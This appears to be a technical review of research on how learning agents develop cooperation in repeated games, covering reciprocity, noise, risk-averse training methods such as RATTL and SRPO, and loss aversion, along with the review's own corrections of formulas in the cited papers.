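Both populations reach a point where every agent has q = 0.001, so agents differ only in p. Cooperation is then rare. Even two agents that would each return cooperation 90% of the time cooperate in only about 1% of rounds, because neither is likely to start.

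The average p is higher in the population with equal learning rates, but the highest values are higher in the population with varied rates. The highest values matter more because of how reciprocal pairs reinforce each other. When the cost-benefit ratio is 1/2 and two agents with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9 meet, each pulls the other's p up about 42 times as strongly as a constant defector would pull it down. If both are at 0.6 instead, each one's pull is too weak to offset even one defector. A few strong reciprocators can therefore start to recover in a population of defectors, while a larger number of moderate ones may not.

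Wolfe and Plotkin tested how much of the outcome was already determined by the start of the unforgiving phase by changing the learning rates at that point. The population with varied rates still came to cooperate when they gave it a single, sufficiently low rate, and the other population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates. Differences in learning speed had affected the outcome earlier, by preserving high values of p.

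They also prove that a population in this phase ends in permanent defection if an upper bound on every agent's incentive to raise p is negative. All agents then lower p, which lowers the bound further, and they reach constant defection in a finite number of steps. The population with equal rates did not meet this condition when it entered the phase, but it did by step 1,900.

The corresponding result for cooperation is weaker. If a constant defector would gain by raising p, so would everyone else, and the whole population moves to tit-for-tat. But the proof assumes q stays at its minimum. In the full model q must eventually start rising, because agents gain by forgiving defections once every agent's degree of reciprocity is above the threshold. The population with varied rates left the unforgiving phase before it met the condition, so no theorem covers its path to cooperation. The evidence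 for that path comes from simulations, including a version of the model with an infinite population.

### Generous tit-for-tat and its weakness

In the population with varied learning rates, agents close to tit-for-tat began to forgive more at around step 4,600. Faster learners joined them before slower ones did. By step 5,800, every agent returned cooperation as often as the model allowed, and the average forgiveness was 0.41. Average forgiveness then rose slowly toward 0.499, the value for generous tit-for-tat at this cost-benefit ratio.

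Near that value, the most forgiving agents learned to earn more by lowering p, since their partners were now lenient enough to exploit. The rest of the population became less forgiving in response, and all but one of the agents that had begun exploiting others went back to full reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin followed a reduced population of 125 agents for another ten billion steps at much higher learning rates. The population moved steadily closer to generous tit-for-tat but didn't quite reach it.

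A second theorem explains why forgiveness settles there. Among populations that return cooperation as often as possible, the only one in which no agent has a reason to change how often it forgives is the one where everyone plays generous tit-for-tat. Its members earn nearly as much as they would if everyone always cooperated. With payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 and the same error rate, each would earn about 0.749 a round.

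The theorem doesn't imply that a population will reach this point, or stay there if disturbed. Generous tit-for-tat is exactly at the threshold, so every strategy earns the same against it, and an agent neither gains nor loses by switching to another. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, the degree of reciprocity drops below the threshold and every agent gains by defecting more.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all agents move to the same strategy below the threshold and share one learning rate that isn't too high, they never return to generous tit-for-tat. Agents with identical strategies and rates make identical changes, so they all decline together. In a simulated population of this kind, raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth was enough to cause defection. When learning rates varied, slow learners kept their high values of p, and the population recovered.

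The proof does not cover shocks that affect agents differently, but simulations did. Each run started 250 agents at generous tit-for-tat, then shifted the p and q of a random share of them by small random amounts. There were 500 runs with equal learning rates and 500 with varied ones. Every agent went back to returning cooperation as often as possible in every run with varied rates, while no agent did in any run with equal rates.

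In further tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, cooperation became more common as the benefit grew relative to the cost. A wider spread of learning rates let populations cooperate at some ratios where a narrower spread failed, but at others no spread was enough. For a given ratio and spread, populations of 10 had mixed outcomes, while those of 1,000 almost always ended the same way, because the share of agents that keep a high p depends less on luck in a large population.

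The model also assumes that each agent knows exactly how a small change in its strategy would affect its payoff against the whole population. A realistic learner would have to estimate this from a sample of partners, and the authors say they don't know how that would change the outcome.

### Pairs, crowds and noise

In experiments by Weis and colleagues and by Meulemans and colleagues, agents also needed a mix of partners to learn to cooperate. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, partners vary because they learn at different speeds, but random noise can also create variety. When all agents had the same learning rate and each update included random shifts, the population again settled close to generous tit-for-tat.

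Even with noise, 98.9% of 1,000 pairs of learners that played only each other fell below 5% cooperation. The rest had started out fairly cooperative and stayed near full cooperation. However, the noise was at least ten times smaller for these pairs than in the population, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in cooperation comes from the number of partners.

*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) gives further evidence that the number of learners matters. Its learners met at random in a large population and adjusted only slightly after each encounter. Selfish learning in stable pairs often ended badly, but these populations could reach the highest possible average payoff, even when all agents learned at the same speed. Agents rarely met the same partner twice, so they couldn't lead a particular partner into an outcome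 that was bad for both.

Random fluctuations can help pairs that learn in a different way. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents using a close relative of Q-learning. They first removed chance from learning by having each agent update on exact averages, as if it had watched infinitely many rounds. At best, 40–50% of random starting points then led to lasting cooperation. When the agents instead learned from batches of a few thousand rounds, which gave imperfect estimates, the figure rose above 80%.

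The researchers suggest that the fluctuations knock learners out of uncooperative habits more easily than out of cooperative ones. Agents still had to value the future highly and experiment only occasionally. They also needed about 100,000 rounds of practice when they learned in batches and a million when they updated after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn think Sandholm and Crites may have seen so little cooperation between Q-learners partly because their trials were too short.

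These pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners did, rather than tit-for-tat, which is not a stable outcome for them. Win-stay, lose-shift depends on a player's own last move as well as the partner's, so Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, which respond only to the partner, could not have learned it. This may partly explain why noise helped one kind of pair and not the other.

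Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes without randomness. If one of two players using it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after. But it is much less cautious than tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector it cooperates every second round and earns 0.125 on average, half the safe value.

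## When risk aversion prevents cooperation and when it helps

The agents described so far either follow a rule that makes them more careful after a loss or learn through play to withdraw cooperation. A designer can also build caution into the training objective, so that an agent prefers a smaller but more dependable reward. This makes players less willing to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but more willing in tasks where a player can leave the work to its partner.

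### Penalizing variable rewards in the Stag Hunt

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study a Stag Hunt in which hunting hare pays the same whatever the partner does. In one version, two stag hunters earn 5 each, a lone stag hunter earns −5, and a hare hunter always earns 2. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5, on average. This is at least 2 when q is at least 0.7. In general, the threshold is

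$$p^{*}=\frac{r_h-r_s}{r_c-r_s}$$

where r_c is the payoff for hunting stag together, r_s for hunting stag alone and r_h for hunting hare.

Now suppose that training penalizes variable rewards. Ganguly and colleagues use entropic value-at-risk, a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and approximate it by subtracting β standard deviations from the average reward. Hunting hare carries no penalty, because its payoff is certain. Hunting stag yields one of two payoffs that are 10 apart, so its standard deviation is 10√(q(1 − q)). The agent hunts stag only if

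$$10q-5-10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\ge\;2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\;\ge\;0.7+\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

With β = 0.5, the partner has to hunt stag at least 87% of the time, and with β = 1, at least 94%. The formula that Ganguly and colleagues print understates the problem they describe, because it divides the penalty by the payoff difference of 10 twice, which lowers the threshold for β = 0.5 to 72%.

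The approximation is rough because it treats a reward with two possible values as if it followed a bell curve, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. Only hunting stag has an uncertain reward, so a penalty for uncertainty can only raise the threshold. The threshold also rises in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, where defecting is half as risky as hunting stag. With β = 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

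The "price of paranoia" in the title compares the players' joint payoff with what they would earn if the agent always played safe. Two stag hunters together earn 10 and two hare hunters earn 4, so the ratio is 2.5. The two trained ARCTIC agents that started a Stag Hunt with no risk capital reached about 1.08 on the same measure, out of a possible 4.

### Taking smaller learning steps

Ganguly and colleagues propose that an agent should learn less from hunting stag when its partner is unpredictable, instead of penalizing variable rewards. A partner that is also learning will sometimes hunt hare to see what happens. An ordinary learner may treat these experiments as a lasting change in the partner's behavior and stop cooperating.

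Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag. Whenever the agent hunts stag, the algorithm multiplies the resulting learning signal by a trust factor:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

With β = 1, the factor is 0.95 for a partner who hunts stag 95% of the time and 0.8 for one who does so half the time. The agent learns at full strength from hunting hare. A version of the algorithm also adjusts β during training, raising it when rewards fall.

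The trust factor shrinks the lessons of successful stag hunts as well as failed ones, so its overall effect depends on the baseline b, the recent average reward with which the agent compares each new reward. In the game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the agent is equally drawn to stag and hare when

$$\frac{(10q-5)-b}{1+\beta q(1-q)}=2-b$$

With β = 1, an agent that has recently averaged 4 lowers its threshold from 0.7 to about 0.65, so it keeps cooperating with a slightly less reliable partner. If it has recently averaged 0, its threshold rises to about 0.74. The trust factor therefore helps an agent sustain cooperation that has been going well but makes it harder to start cooperating after a bad spell.

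Even when risk aversion helps, the effect is temporary. When the partner hunts stag 70% of the time, both choices earn 2 on average, so the agent's recent average soon approaches 2. With b = 2, the threshold returns to 0.7 for any β.

Ganguly and colleagues claim more generally that the threshold falls by βp*(1 − p*) divided by the payoff difference. This formula matches the equation above only when the baseline is one point higher than the payoff for hare. For the same game and β = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.679, but their list of predictions gives 0.58.

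They also claim that an ordinary learner's cooperation collapses irreversibly. For a learner that starts slightly above the threshold, they give

$$p(t)\approx p^{*}+\epsilon\,e^{-\lambda\delta t}$$

where ϵ is the starting distance from the threshold, δ is how often the partner experiments, and λ grows with the learning rate. Suppose p* is 0.7, ϵ is 0.1 and λδ is 0.014. The distance then halves about every 50 episodes, so p falls to 0.75, then 0.725, and so on toward 0.7. It never drops below 0.7, so the collapse does not follow from the formula.

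A run of bad luck could push a learner across the threshold, but the formula doesn't account for chance. It also uses the agent's own rate of cooperation, while the reward for hunting stag depends on the partner's rate. If two learners both hunt stag less than 70% of the time, each gives the other a reason to do so even less, and cooperation does break down. But an agent that has fallen below 70% has an incentive to recover as long as its partner stays above 70%.

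### How the smaller steps worked in practice

In their main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues added the trust factor to PPO and trained the agents for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random strategy at every step. With β = 1, the agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time. Ordinary PPO fluctuated around 63%, or around 75% in a version with extra noise in the opponent's strategy. With β = −1, which makes the agent learn more from hunting stag when its partner is unpredictable, it hunted stag about 10% of the time.

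The opponent in this experiment did not learn, so the agent never faced the problem the algorithm was meant to solve, in which two learners destabilize each other's learning. The difference between 92% and 10% is also much larger than a small shift in the threshold would normally produce.

A separate experiment varied the noise in the partner's behavior from 0 to 40%. At 40% noise, agents with β = 1 or 2 ended up cooperating only about half the time, while risk-neutral agents and those with β = −1 stayed above 90%. In this experiment β = 1 is labeled "risk-averse", but in the earlier one, where it did best, it is labeled "risk-seeking".

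The two results would fit together if the second experiment penalized variable rewards instead of shrinking learning steps. Ganguly and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that such penalties harm cooperation, but they don't explain the difference between the two methods. The experiment also counts against their claim that risk-neutral learners collapse under severe noise. The threshold calculation is a stronger argument against penalizing variable rewards in a Stag Hunt than these experiments are.

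### Preparing for a partner who stops working

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which players share a reward but each pays for its own effort. A player in such a game can free-ride by leaving the work to its partner. They train agents to be wary of uncertainty about the partner's behavior, which they call strategic risk aversion. The agent maximizes

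$$U^{\tau}(x,y)=\min_{p}\Bigl[\,U(x,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)\Bigr]$$

where x is the agent's strategy, y is the partner's actual strategy and U is the agent's average payoff. The agent plans for an imaginary partner p that tries to hurt it. The term KL(p, y) measures how far this imaginary partner departs from the real one, and larger departures count against it. When τ is close to zero, the agent plans for the partner it actually has, and as τ grows it plans for something closer to the worst case. A further parameter, ε, makes both players randomize a little.

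In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose to work or rest. Both earn 1 if at least one of them works, minus 0.4 for any player who works. If the partner works 90% of the time, resting earns 0.9 on average and working always earns 0.6, so a risk-neutral agent rests. At τ = 3.4, a resting agent plans as if its partner worked only 23% of the time, which lowers the value of resting to 0.6. The value of working stays at 0.6 because it doesn't depend on the partner, so above that level of risk aversion the agent prefers to work.

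With ε = 0.2, this game has an equilibrium in which one risk-neutral player works 88% of the time and the other 20%. As both players become more risk-averse, the difference shrinks, and it disappears when τ reaches about 0.8, where both work 60% of the time. At τ = 10, both work 79% of the time.

Free-riding can go unnoticed while partners train together, because the task still gets done. The trouble starts when players from different pairs meet.

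| Players | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| A hard worker and its usual free-rider | 91% |
| Two free-riders from different pairs | 35% |
| Two hard workers from different pairs | 99% |
| Any two risk-averse players with τ = 10 | 96% |

Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any given amount of free-riding, which they measure as the difference between the players' average costs. Halving the largest difference allowed can take up to four times as much risk aversion. The guarantee is very conservative. In the example, it requires τ to be above about 62 to rule out a difference of more than 0.2, although free-riding has already disappeared at τ = 0.8.

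### Two robots and one load

A second theorem by Qu and colleagues covers games in which the shared reward depends on the players' total effort, with diminishing returns. In these games, the average shared reward keeps rising as players become more risk-averse, up to the point where the imaginary partner could do unlimited damage.

They illustrate this with two robots pushing an object toward a target at distance 1. If the robots push with forces a₁ and a₂, both lose half the squared distance between a₁ + a₂ and the target, and each also loses half the square of its own force. A robot that expects its partner to push less will push harder to make up for it. In equilibrium each robot's average force is

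$$m=\frac{1}{3-\tau\varepsilon/2}$$

The paper's main text leaves out the division by 2, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. The payoffs below leave out a fixed loss from the robots' random variation.

| Risk aversion, τε | Force per robot | Total force | Shared reward | Each robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.800 | −0.020 | −0.100 |
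| 1.8 | 0.476 | 0.952 | −0.001 | −0.115 |

Risk-neutral robots push too little because each weighs its effort against its own benefit and ignores its partner's. Some risk aversion corrects this. At τε = 1, each robot happens to push exactly as hard as is best for both. Beyond that, the object ends up closer to the target, but the extra effort outweighs the improvement. By τε = 1.8, the robots are worse off than if they had been risk-neutral.

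The effect depends on τ and ε together because the imaginary partner can misbehave more when the real one is already somewhat random. If the real partner's force were completely predictable, risk aversion would change nothing.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues train neural networks this way by replacing each agent's partner with an adversary. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward, but is penalized for departing from the partner's current behavior. They compared this method, SRPO, with ordinary PPO, then paired the trained agents with partners the agents had not trained with.

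In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents shared a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 for moving and 2 for a collision. PPO always produced a pair in which one agent free-rode, avoiding movement and letting the other do the work. When two free-riders from different pairs played together, they did badly. With SRPO, both agents contributed, earned more than the PPO agents and did about as well with strangers as with their training partners. Free-riding returned when τ was small.

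SRPO did slightly worse than PPO during training in Tag, a game in which two agents chase a runner. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the game's structure, which doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem about shared rewards. But the SRPO agents' performance dropped much less when they met an unfamiliar teammate or runner. They also coped better with new partners in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

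The language-model test used small Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models solved a grade-school math problem separately, then revised their answers over two more rounds after reading each other's work. A pair succeeded only if both final answers were correct.

| Models | Measure | PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B with Qwen 4B | Both correct | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 0.5B with Qwen 0.6B | Both correct | 60.5% | 62.2% |
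| Qwen 0.6B with untrained Llama 1B | Qwen correct | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 4B with untrained Llama 1B | Qwen correct | 90.1% | 91.7% |

SRPO performed better in all six pairings of Qwen models and all four tests with the Llama model, though the gains ranged from under 2 percentage points to almost 14. An agent that copies its teammate's answer is exposed to the teammate's mistakes, much as a free-rider is exposed to a partner who stops working. But these models faced no explicit penalty for effort, so the results are stronger evidence about resistance to bad advice than about free-riding.

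### Which action depends on the partner

Caution favors whichever action loses less when the partner fails to cooperate. In the usual notation, a cooperator then loses R − S and a defector loses T − P. Caution therefore discourages cooperation when R − S is larger and encourages it when T − P is larger.

The table applies the objective of Qu and colleagues to single rounds of four games. In each game, the partner cooperates 90% of the time. In the shared task, "cooperating" means working. The last row uses payoffs from a grid game in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026). The last two columns give the values of cooperating and defecting, in that order.

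| Game | Cooperator's loss if the partner fails | Defector's loss if the partner fails | Risk-neutral values | Values at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.675, 0.925 | 0.42, 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Shared task | 0 | 1 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.45 |
| Grid game | 1.5 | 3 | 1.85, 2.70 | 0.96, 0.46 |

Caution about a partner turns a cooperator into a defector in the Stag Hunt, but the same caution about the same partner turns a defector into a cooperator in the shared task. In the Stag Hunt, an agent with τ = 5 would cooperate only if its partner cooperated about 98% of the time, while a risk-neutral agent needs 50%. The findings of Ganguly and colleagues and of Qu and colleagues are compatible because the games they concern differ in which action's outcome depends on the partner.

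In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, caution doesn't change how much better defecting is than cooperating. With other payoffs, caution may change the size of that advantage, but defecting is still the better choice in a single round.

The trust factor shrinks the agent's learning steps, which changes how quickly the agent responds to stag hunts, so it matters mainly while the agent is still learning or its partner's behavior is changing. A penalty on variable rewards or an imaginary adversary instead changes what the agent prefers, even if it knows exactly how often its partner cooperates.

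### The grid game

Zhang and Mazumdar use the same kind of strategic risk aversion. Both also co-wrote the SRPO paper, so their experiment tests the idea further but not independently. Two agents start in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Each earns 2 per step when both are in the cooperation zone in the opposite corner. Each agent also has its own defection zone, where it earns 3 per step while the other agent is in the cooperation zone and nothing otherwise. The agent left alone in the cooperation zone then earns 0.5.

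Defecting is therefore the risky choice in this game, since a defector does well only if the other agent cooperates. In a single round, a risk-neutral agent does better by defecting if the probability that its partner cooperates is above one third. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiment, cooperating is better unless the partner is almost certain to cooperate.

Zhang and Mazumdar trained ten pairs of risk-averse agents and ten pairs of risk-neutral ones for 20,000 games of 50 steps each. The risk-averse agents' rewards rose faster and followed a similar course in every run, while the risk-neutral agents' rewards varied widely between runs and did not reliably settle. Two other standard training methods were also unstable. The researchers attribute the difference to risk-neutral agents having two equilibria, in each of which one agent defects and the other puts up with it. In their account,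 risk-averse agents both expect defection to fail, so both cooperate.

The paper also proves that with enough risk aversion and randomness, a game has only one equilibrium of this cautious kind. This makes learning more predictable but not necessarily more cooperative. In a Stag Hunt, the remaining equilibrium could be the one in which both players mostly hunt hare.

### Caution without retaliation

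Unlike tit-for-tat, none of these agents retaliates. RATTL's trust factor reduces how much the agent learns from a failed stag hunt, so the agent responds more slowly to defection. SRPO has the agent work more itself to prepare for a partner who may stop working.

A selfish partner can take advantage of this, because in the shared task, a partner facing an agent that always works earns 1 by resting and only 0.6 by working. Qu and colleagues' theorem rules out large amounts of free-riding only if both players are risk-averse. A risk-averse agent paired with an ordinary free-rider gets the task done but gives the free-rider no reason to change.

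In the grid game, policies depend only on the agents' current positions, and an agent that enters its defection zone has to stay there until the game ends. The other agent can see this and could refuse to cooperate, which would cut the defector's reward from 3 to 0. But it would then lose the 0.5 it earns per step in the cooperation zone, and the defector could not respond by leaving the defection zone. The other agent therefore does best by cooperating anyway.

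A different kind of aversion gives learners a reason to resist such deals. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, made Q-learners dislike earning less than their partners. Economists usually use "loss aversion" for a stronger dislike of losses than liking of equal gains, but here it means an aversion to falling behind. In their game, two players repeatedly choose between a high and a low reward, and neither gets anything if both go for the same one. Each player experiences its reward rᵢ as

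$$u_i=r_i-\alpha\,\max(0,\;s_j-s_i)$$

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the totals of the player's and its partner's last two rewards.

Suppose the high reward is 4, the low reward is 1 and α is 0.5. A player who always takes the low reward falls behind by 6 over two rounds. The penalty for being behind is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which turns its reward of 1 into −2. It would rather keep trying for the high reward, even if both players end up with nothing. If they take turns getting the high reward, their two-round totals are equal and there is no penalty.

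In simulations of 100 pairs over 10,000 rounds, raising α from 0 to 0.5 made turn-taking appear sooner. It also made turn-taking possible in a version of the game where players could change direction while moving toward a reward. Without the penalty, players in that version learned to keep switching direction and put off the decision indefinitely. In the simpler version, players without the penalty could also learn to take turns, but they needed more than 100,000 rounds, compared with about 25 for people. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla note that some pairs with the penalty stayed deadlocked, possibly because they had not trained long enough.
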